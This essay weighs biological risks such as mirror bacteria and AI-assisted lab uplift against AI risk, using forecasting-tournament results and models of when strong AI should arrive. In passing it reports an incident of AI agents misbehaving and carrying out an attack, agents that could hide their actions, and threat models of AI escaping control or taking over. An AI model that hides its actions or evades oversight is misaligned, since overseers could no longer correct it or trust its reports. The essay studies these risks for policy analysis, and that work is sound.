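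*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to stop an infection by bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Many of the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might fail too. The 38 scientists who wrote the paper could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

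If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, known epidemiology limits biological harm less than the AI argument assumes. The epidemic equation describes diseases that people catch from one another, but mirror bacteria living in soil or water could keep infecting people even if no patient infected anyone else.

A few people had warned about the danger of mirror life before 2024. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject, Smith (2025) lists a 1992 letter in *Science* noting that mirror life would resist attack from normal life, and a 2010 *WIRED* article with a similar warning. But nobody had completed a thorough analysis. In 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research that included mirror life, according to Ornes in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Biologists could have identified the risk much earlier if more of them had looked for it.

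Scientists still disagree about the risks of mirror life. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington, who expects mirror bacteria to be at a severe competitive disadvantage and to survive poorly. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls many of the risks scientific extrapolations and notes that nobody could confirm some of them without making the organism.

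Smith estimates that mirror bacteria could plausibly be created in 10 to 30 years. The Straits Times reports that progress since the warning may have shortened that time. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota described a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living parts, that could grow and divide for a few generations. It was neither mirrored nor truly alive. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that AI more powerful than today's could allow mirror bacteria to be created considerably sooner.

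Mirror life shows that biological risks can also be surprising in form and severity. It is weaker evidence about accessible weapons, because creating it would still take enormous resources and expertise. People also had more warning of it than of the July incident. Biologists worked out the danger from known chemistry and immunology at least a decade before anybody could build the organism, whereas Cotra and her colleagues had to reconstruct the agents' actions once the attack had already happened.

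### What greater uncertainty justifies

Greater uncertainty about AI risk would not by itself make it the larger risk. Suppose two dangers would each cause 100 units of harm if they happened. Experts are sure that the first has a 10% probability, but think the second is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 19%. The mean probability is 10% for both, so each has an expected harm of 10 units.

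Now suppose that a safety programme costs 8 units and prevents the disaster completely, and that a study could reveal the true probability before anybody has to decide:

| | Danger N | Danger W |
|---|---|---|
| Possible probability | 10% | 1% or 19% |
| Mean probability | 10% | 10% |
| Expected loss with no action | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the programme without a study | 8 | 8 |
| Expected cost after a study, before paying for it | 8 | 4.5 |

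The study is worthless for N because it can't change the decision. For W, there is an even chance that the study finds a probability of 1%, in which case it is better to skip the programme and accept an expected loss of 1 unit. Otherwise it is better to pay the 8 units for the programme. The average is 4.5 units, compared with 8 without the study, so the study is worth up to 3.5 units. Greater uncertainty can therefore justify spending more on research even when the expected harm is the same.

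Uncertainty about an annual risk can lower the chance of at least one disaster over many years. If the annual risk is certain to be 1%, the chance over 50 years is 39.5%. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and stays the same every year, the mean is still 1%, but the chance over 50 years is only 33.3%. It is lower because much of the extra risk in the high-risk case falls in years after a first disaster.

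Greater uncertainty about when a technology will arrive can justify acting earlier. Suppose the arrival dates of two dangerous technologies are normally distributed around 2040, with standard deviations of two and six years. The first has a 10% chance of arriving before about mid-2037, and the second has a 10% chance of arriving before early 2032. A government that needs five years to build a safeguard, and wants a 90% chance of having it ready in time, must start in 2032 for the first and in 2027 for the second. The drawback of starting early is that the second technology is also more likely to arrive very late, which would leave the safeguard unused for years.

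Two risks with the same expected number of deaths can differ in expected harm, but only for someone who thinks harm grows faster than the number of deaths. A certain loss of 10 million lives and a 1 in 820 chance of losing all 8.2 billion have the same expected number of deaths. Anyone who also values future generations will consider the second worse, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The difference comes from how much they value the future rather than from the uncertainty itself.

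Whether to study a risk or take precautions first depends largely on when the information would arrive and what we would give up by taking precautions. Both considerations favour early precaution against mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect few reliable warning signs and argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Adamala and colleagues see little benefit in creating mirror organisms, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. Governments have begun to act on this reasoning. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, although no binding worldwide ban exists.

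Precaution has greater drawbacks for AI, because general restrictions would also delay its benefits. Research is also more useful, since people can already study the systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

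However, research may not provide a warning in time. Cotra doubts that the next serious incident will be as visible, because agents could hide their actions better and companies could play down the problem. Bengio's answer to such uncertainty is "agnostic prudence", which favours measures that don't require knowing the form of the danger in advance, such as monitoring, licensing and tests of what models can do. He cites the international rules on biological agents as a precedent, because they don't depend on which pathogen somebody might use.

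## How well have forecasters predicted progress in each field?

Forecasters have tended to predict that AI would reach high test scores later than it did, and they overestimated how much the AI models of mid-2025 would help laboratory novices. The evidence comes mainly from three exercises that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 2022 and early 2026. None of them tested a forecast of when biological weapons would become accessible, so the record covers forecasts of AI and its usefulness in biology much better than forecasts of biology itself.

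### The tournament's resolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts of the 169 participants in the institute's 2022 tournament with the outcomes. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The resolved questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

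Three of the AI questions concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

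| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An outcome given a 25% probability should happen one time in four, so most of the specialists' forecasts were not clearly wrong individually. But all four results were better than forecasters had expected, and the superforecasters had considered them much less likely than the specialists had.

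For each of the four outcomes, the specialists' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. The outcomes are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models probably raised all four results. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the specialists' forecasts by no more than about four to one. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, which would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

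Specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, but in that field their optimism made them less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Accessible biological weapons depend on supplies and physical work as well as software, so forecasts about them could be wrong in either direction.

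Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

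### What the biological questions could test

The resolved questions about bioweapons provide much weaker evidence than the AI questions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives forecasts of how many biological attacks will each kill more than 1,000 people by 2050. The median forecasts for state and non-state attacks add up to 3.4 for the specialists and 2 for the superforecasters.

If the expected attacks were spread evenly over 28 years, the specialists' forecast would imply 0.36 attacks in the first three years and the superforecasters' 0.21. When the expected number is λ and attacks are independent, the chance of none is

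P(none) = e^(−λ).

The chance of three years without such an attack is about 70% under the specialists' forecast and 81% under the superforecasters'. The public record suggests that no such attack occurred in those three years, which favours the superforecasters by only 1.2 to 1. Both groups could be badly wrong about the risk without it showing in so short a period.

The tournament had 14 questions on biological risk, and none was about when a small group would be able to make a weapon. Two of them, on malaria deaths and on the uptake of mRNA vaccines for diseases not caused by coronaviruses, were due to resolve in 2024. They could test forecasters' knowledge of public health but not of weapons. Only 14 people took part as experts in biological risk, and eight of them were graduate students.

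### The 2025 survey

The institute's next exercise, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on how AI would affect biological risk. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates.

Respondents estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then revised that estimate for each of 13 AI capabilities, supposing that a test in early 2026 had shown AI to have it. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' answers were similar.

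Respondents also forecast when AI would reach each capability, and most chose dates between 2030 and 2040. The median forecast for the virology test was after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best of five teams by April 2025. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The forecast was wrong by more than five years, but respondents may have misjudged how well people and AI could already do on the test as much as they misjudged future progress. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers measured human and AI performance on the test only after seeing the survey's results. Respondents therefore had to guess how well virologists would do as well as how quickly AI would improve. The virologists found the test very hard, so the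 score that AI had to match was lower than someone might expect from "a team of top experts".

Early arrivals are also the only errors anyone could have detected by then, because a capability forecast for 2032 cannot be late until 2032 has passed. The institute reported one of the 13 capabilities as reached and another as probably reached. Some of the other 11 may still arrive later than respondents expected, so the two early ones do not establish that the forecasts as a whole were too late.

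The 1.5% estimate of annual risk depends on the experts' judgement of what a high test score would mean in practice, so AI passing the test does not show that the risk is now 1.5%. The same survey gives reason to doubt that judgement. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a live influenza virus, slightly below the figure for passing a written test. Enabling millions of people to make a virus should be far more dangerous than answering questions about one. Either the experts took a high test score as a sign of much wider abilities, or their answers were too imprecise to separate the two cases.

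### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The third exercise concerned practical help. In August 2025 Active Site approached the institute for forecasts of its trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents predicted the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

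| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, although they knew the most about the work. They expected more than four times as many novices to succeed without AI as actually did. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the techniques are for beginners, or had mostly taught students who had help.

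The virologists predicted the effect of AI better than the superforecasters did. Their medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, compared with 2 times for the superforecasters and 2.25 times for the whole sample. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis estimated the ratio for the core tasks at 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That interval is wide, and a ratio of medians is not any particular person's forecast. But the superforecasters were clearly more accurate only on the success rates, and a policymaker may care more about the difference that AI makes.

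Even that lead is uncertain. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups' forecasts. When they resampled their respondents thousands of times, the superforecasters came first and the virologists last in more than three-quarters of the samples. A different set of 17 virologists could plausibly have changed the order.

### How much the result changed estimates of risk

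Before the results, respondents also estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. By then, AI had matched the virologists' test score, which experts in the earlier survey had expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels had different members, but the second panel used a broader definition, which should have made its estimate higher. Its members may not have heard about the test score, or may have doubted that it mattered much.

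Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's results and forecast again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Such a small response is reasonable because the respondents' definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about either. Respondents lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus from start to finish by much more.

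The fall in the median was also tiny compared with the disagreement between respondents. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may have moved towards the group rather than responded to the evidence.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how they would estimate the risk if the trial were repeated in 2026 with different results. The median estimate would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and to 1.3% if 50% succeeded. A tenfold increase in novices' success would therefore raise the estimated risk only about fourfold, which suggests respondents saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

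Respondents did not expect either result soon. Their median forecasts for the AI group were 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, both clear enough to test.

### Why the two errors point in opposite directions

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices. These errors are compatible because a novice needs more than correct answers. It is less clear how much of the overestimate reflects a real gap between tests and laboratory work.

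Chance could explain the gap between forecast and result in the internet-only group, but the forecasts for the AI group were too high. If 12% of novices could succeed with the internet alone, as the median respondent forecast, there would be about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes among the 76 in that group, so that forecast may have been nearly right. If 27% could succeed with AI, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. Even with the superforecasters' 16%, it would be only 0.4%.

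Forecasters may expect too much of any intervention. *Forecasting Social Science* examines 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects posted between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments, although their average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be large. This tendency may partly explain the forecasting error in the Active Site trial, and that part of the error may have little to do with AI. It cannot explain the virologists' forecast of 30% for novices without AI, because that group received no treatment.

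A third possibility is that participants used AI badly. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. But Hong and colleagues found that neither the amount of AI use nor the number of images predicted success at growing cells, so more use of the same kind would probably not have changed the result much. Better questions might have changed it, but counts of words or images don't measure the quality of questions.

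The contrast with computer-based work suggests that the gap is real. Zhang and colleagues found that AI greatly improved novices' accuracy on biology problems at a computer, so those novices could make good use of its answers. They conclude that AI can now supply procedural expertise that used to be a natural barrier to dangerous experiments. The Active Site result suggests a narrower conclusion, at least for mid-2025 models, which is that AI can supply much of the written part of that expertise but less of what people need at the laboratory bench.

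Respondents were predicting how novices would do with the models of summer 2025, so later improvements cannot explain why they were wrong. The models' age does matter when applying the result to the present, and the forecasters' 7% for 2026 may prove too low for the same reason that earlier forecasts of test scores did.

METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a co-author of the Active Site trial, reports that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether test scores still predict practical results. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the virology test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. He considers skilled staff a bigger constraint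 than money, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year.

He also warns that such trials may underestimate what AI can do in practice, because people take time to learn to use a model and other companies take months to build tools around it. Until somebody repeats the trial, it is reasonable to conclude that the forecasters were wrong about 2025 models and to leave open whether they will be wrong about later ones.

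### Later forecasts of AI

Some forecasts of AI progress since the tournament have been too high. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can repair faults in real software, and the best score was 72% when forecasters made their predictions for 2025. Some forecast about 90% by the end of the year, noting that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. The actual score was around 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the forecasters' arguments as broadly right and the shortfall as puzzling. Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated progress may overcorrect, especially when a score is already near its ceiling.

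Other forecasts seem to have been too slow again, including Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast of how much AI would speed up its own development.

AI's own skill at forecasting has been another test. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters by their Brier scores. For a set of N questions, the score is

Brier = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always answered 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters 0.081 and the best AI model in its sample 0.101. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to catch up, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one to two.

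Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If so, both predictions were too late, and Silver's was late by a decade. Good Judgment, the company that manages the superforecasters, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute compares new AI models with human forecasts it collected in 2024, and uses a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable every month. The company has a commercial reason to defend its forecasters, but its objection is serious because the people and the newest models did not answer the same questions. Cowen's prediction still looks much better than Silver's, since the models had nearly closed the gap by either account.

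### From three years to 2100

So far, accuracy on short-range questions has not shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view about catastrophe.

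Forecasting the next few years and forecasting a global catastrophe require different skills. Over three years, a forecaster can do well by assuming that trends will continue and that rare events won't happen. A forecaster who made the same assumptions about global catastrophes would score almost perfectly until one happened. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved quickly, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* treats it as an open question whether their skill extends to forecasts many decades ahead.

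Waiting will not settle the disagreement either. In the tournament, the AI specialists' median chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%. A century without a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by only 1.1 to 1, because they gave that outcome a 98% chance and the specialists gave it 88%. A catastrophe would favour the specialists by nearly six to one, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

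The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that strong AI exists. On another question, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. The AI question is likely to show a clearer difference in accuracy between the groups, since their forecasts on the biological question agree.

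Questions about the steps leading to a biological disaster would be more informative. The tournament's organisers suggest asking what share of DNA suppliers will screen their customers and orders, how many people will graduate with degrees in virology, and how far AI will advance in understanding biology. Each question could be resolved within a few years. Together with repeated laboratory trials, the answers would let forecasters of biological risk correct their forecasts often, as AI forecasters already can when new models are released.

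## Would it be safer for strong AI to arrive first?

If developers already knew how to make strong AI safe, it would probably be better for it to arrive before accessible biological weapons. They don't know yet, so the practical choice is whether to develop it quickly or take more time. That depends on how much safer the extra time would make AI, and how likely a different disaster is in the meantime. Published estimates of the chance that a pathogen will end civilisation are low enough that even slow progress in AI safety would justify waiting.

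### Why the order might matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known early case for facing AI first in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). He compared AI with nanotechnology, not biology. He expected safe AI to help people considerably in dealing with nanotechnology, but saw no way for nanotechnology to make safe AI easier. Nanotechnology might even do harm by making computers much more powerful, which would let people build AI that they understood less well. He therefore wanted people to face AI first, other things being equal, and he extended this view to any technology that carries a catastrophic risk and makes AI neither easier nor harder to build.

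Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar argument. If strong AI arrives first and is safe, it can remove the later dangers, so humanity faces only the risk from AI. If the other dangers arrive first, humanity faces them and then the risk from AI. With a 10% existential risk from AI and 3% from biological weapons, the chance of survival is 90% if AI comes first and about 87% (0.97 × 0.9) if the weapons do.

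This gain exists only if safe AI would remove all of the biological risk and the AI risk is 10% in either order. But rushing to finish AI first could make the AI more dangerous. If the AI risk rose to 14%, the chance of survival would be 86%, lower than if the weapons had come first.

Biology might also help make AI safe, which would weaken Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote in 2008 that enhancing human intelligence would make safe AI easier, but he expected the enhancement to come too late. Although he was one of the first people to argue for facing AI before other dangers, he now wants it to come much later. By 2025 he and Nate Soares were calling for a global ban on advanced AI. They also suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

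Governments could also make it more likely that strong AI arrives first by slowing dangerous biology instead of hurrying AI. Bostrom's book calls the general policy differential technological development, which means slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Yudkowsky thought a small group could speed up a useful technology, but slowing a dangerous one takes broad political support and stopping it may take everyone's agreement. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) adds that AI's benefits, and the advantage it gives competitors, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. These are good reasons to doubt that AI can be delayed for long, but they apply less to narrow areas of biology with few commercial uses, such as mirror life.

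### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's book also distinguishes state risk from step risk. A state risk accumulates as long as a situation lasts. People who live below an unstable slope face a state risk, and moving away sooner reduces it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as a surgical operation. Having the operation a year earlier doesn't make it safer, but waiting for a better surgeon might. Toby Ord uses the term "transition risk" for the same idea.

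Accessible biological weapons are mainly a state risk, because each year that many people can make them adds another chance that somebody will use one. The danger of strong AI escaping control is mainly a step risk, which depends on how well prepared developers are when they first build such a system. Delaying strong AI therefore increases the total biological risk but may reduce the AI risk.

Strong AI could pose both step and state risks. If many companies and governments ran strong AI systems for decades, somebody could misuse one in any year, which would be a state risk. Biology also has step risks, such as the creation of the first mirror bacterium.

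### What a year of delay has to achieve

Let b be the annual existential risk that safe AI would end, and let p(d) be the existential risk from AI if it arrives after d years of delay. The probability of surviving both the wait and the arrival of AI is

S(d) = (1 − b)^d × (1 − p(d)).

Another year of delay multiplies the first factor by 1 − b, so it helps only if the AI risk falls by more than b(1 − p)/(1 − b), which is about b(1 − p) when b is small.

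Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics over a century is equivalent to about 0.034% a year. If the AI risk is 10%, delaying strong AI by a year would reduce the total risk as long as it lowered the AI risk by more than 0.03 percentage points. If the pandemic risk were 1% a year, the AI risk would have to fall by about 0.9 points.

The best length of delay also depends on how quickly safety work succeeds. The following results start from an AI risk of 10% and suppose that each year of work removes a fixed share of whatever risk remains:

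| Annual background risk (b) | Share of AI risk removed each year | Best delay | AI risk on arrival | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034% | 10% | 33 years | 0.3% | 98.6% |
| 0.034% | 2% | 89 years | 1.7% | 95.4% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 22 years | 1.0% | 96.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 37 years | 4.7% | 91.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 1 year | 9.0% | 90.1% |
| 1% | 2% | None | 10% | 90.0% |

When the background risk is low, slower safety progress makes the best delay longer, because the work takes more time and each year of it is still worthwhile. But when the background risk is 1%, slower progress removes the case for any delay.

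*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) studied the same trade-off. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to deploy AI is when the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the background risk, which is equivalent to the rule above. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. Binder also warned that selfish actors who valued their own survival would accept larger risks, so spreading AI safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. A technique that made AI somewhat safer could persuade a reckless developer to go ahead.

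Whether delaying strong AI is worthwhile depends heavily on b. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Suppose it would otherwise arrive in 2028 with an existential risk of 10%. At Ord's rate, the twelve-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by about 0.4 percentage points. With b at 1% a year, the chance of surviving the wait is only 88.6%, so the delay would do more harm than good even if it eliminated the AI risk. If the initial AI risk were 50%, the delay would still be worthwhile at the same b, provided it lowered that risk by at least 6 or 7 points.

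Forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens imply an even lower b than Ord's figure. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists' median was 1% by 2100, or about 0.013% a year, and the superforecasters' was 0.01%, or about 0.0001% a year. Nuclear war and other dangers also belong in b if safe AI would end them. But biological weapons alone give little reason to hurry AI unless these forecasts are far too low.

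An early version of the AI-first argument relied on a much higher background risk. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a partly ironic forum post, recalls that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, put the chance of human extinction from it above 70%, and urged people to build safe AI as fast as they could. If that 70% had been spread evenly over the years to 2015, b would have been about 7% a year. Delaying AI by a year would then have made sense only if it cut an AI risk of 10% by about 7 points, so rushing would have seemed sensible. The catastrophe did not happen, and anyone who greatly overestimates the background risk will accept far too much risk from AI.

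The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Safe AI ends the background risk completely and immediately.
- The background risk stays constant during the delay, whatever AI can already do.
- Strong AI poses its danger once, on arrival.
- Every developer observes the delay.
- Only existential catastrophe matters, so a pandemic that killed 500 million people would probably not count.

### Does AI make biology more dangerous first?

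*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), a forum post, disputes the assumption that the background risk stays constant. Its author accepts that a safe superintelligence could prevent an extinction-level pandemic, but expects less capable AI to make one more likely first. Even if every company's models reliably refused dangerous requests, that would not solve the problem, because AI would still speed up biology in general. The author thinks nobody yet knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. If AI compressed a century of research into ten years, somebody might know how by 2036, and governments would have far less time to respond.

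Researchers who study rapid AI progress share part of this concern. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons among the new destructive technologies that such progress could bring.

One reader of the post objected that it assumed AI would speed up biological research but not the work of managing its dangers. The reader pointed to cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Mythos model can help attackers find software flaws, but defenders who get it slightly earlier can fix them. Another reader thought that defence has a natural advantage in cybersecurity but that nobody knows this to be true in biology, where people may have to protect whole ecosystems. The cybersecurity example is only mildly reassuring, because defenders can distribute a software patch in hours, while a vaccine takes much longer to make and deliver.

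The second reader also objected that the post's reasoning would have justified shutting down the internet in 1995. The internet made technical knowledge easier to find and helped extremists meet one another, and the reader guessed that it had at least quadrupled the relevant risks. This is a fair objection to banning a technology solely because it speeds up science. But it also supports the claim that general-purpose technologies can increase biological risk, and it doesn't show that AI leaves that risk unchanged.

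A stronger reply comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a "time of perils", a period in which technology has made humanity able to destroy itself but not yet safe. If the annual risk depends only on the level of technology, moving faster reduces the total risk. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the annual risk at that level and v the speed of progress. The accumulated risk over the dangerous period is then roughly

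∫ (δ(A)/v) dA,

so doubling the speed halves it. Acceleration may raise the risk in the next few years and still lower the total, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level.

Suppose that a century of ordinary research would carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% in total, and that AI compresses it into ten years:

| How the danger arises | Annual risk with AI | Total risk over ten years |
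|---|---|---|
| It depends only on how long people spend at each level of knowledge | 0.1% | 1% |
| Each discovery carries the same risk as before | 1% | 9.6% |
| Each discovery carries twice the risk, because safeguards can't keep up | 2% | 18% |

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether biological danger builds up with each year or with each discovery. The risk from an attacker who needs time to find collaborators grows over time, while the risk of a laboratory accident depends more on how many experiments are run. Safeguards often need laws, inspectors and international agreements, which AI may not speed up much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat policy responses and transition risk as separate cases, so their result for pure state risk is not a general argument for speed. The forum post also concedes that biological risk might be no higher in 2036 with AI than in 2126 without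 it.

If AI raises the background risk, it matters when developers pause. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed GovAI's estimates thought certain AI capabilities would make a deliberate epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths six times as likely each year. If the existential risk rose by the same factor, from 0.034% to about 0.2% a year, a year's delay would have to lower a 10% AI risk by 0.18 percentage points, instead of 0.03, to offset the biological risk during that year. Pausing before AI reaches those capabilities would keep the biological risk lower during the wait.

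### Does protection require control over research?

The forum post argues that AI could eliminate the biological risk only by controlling everything, because if people remain free to use advanced biology, one of them can make a weapon. Preventing this would mean leaving all scientific research to AI or letting a government use AI to watch everyone. A shorter gap between useful AI and all-powerful AI would reduce the biological risk but leave less time to make AI safe. The author therefore expects the biological risk to be lowest in the futures where an AI takeover is most likely.

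This claim is convincing about complete elimination, but the case for AI first doesn't depend on that. If safe AI could end only half of a 1% annual risk, b would be 0.5% and the benefit of having AI early would be about half as large. One reader suggested steering AI towards narrow uses such as monitoring for biological hazards, with checks on how governments use it. The reader didn't expect this to be easy or to work forever, but thought it could gain a lot of time.

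If such weaker systems can protect people, there is less reason to hurry strong AI. Suppose they and ordinary precautions cut the background risk from 1% a year to 0.2%. To justify a year's delay, AI risk would then have to fall by at least 0.18 percentage points, instead of 0.9. Developers could use existing AI for defence while taking longer to build more powerful systems.

Another reader of the post asked whom a safe AI would obey, and worried about what a government that controlled it might do. p should therefore include the probability of a permanent worldwide tyranny. An AI that followed its owners' instructions could end the threat of pandemics and still leave p high. Safety research that makes AI more obedient doesn't reduce the risk of tyranny, and may increase it.

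### Would anyone use the delay well?

A delay can reduce the AI risk only if people use it to make AI safer. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could fail:

- It comes too early, so people conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Development continues in secret or moves to less careful companies and countries.
- An exemption for national security shifts the work to the armed forces.
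- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.
- Weaker AI that already exists continues to cause danger that better AI might have reduced.

In the formula, p(d) could stay flat or even rise. A delay would then lower the chance of survival however small b was. But delay can still be useful under competition. Bostrom thinks a company with a technological lead could use some of it to take extra precautions without a new regulator, and the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. He estimates that current leads are only a few months. Governments would have to impose a longer pause, which brings greater risks of militarisation, cheating and a ban that never ends.

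Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once strong AI exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will still apply. Afterward, they can test the real system directly and perhaps use it to help with the work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower gains after that. He therefore recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

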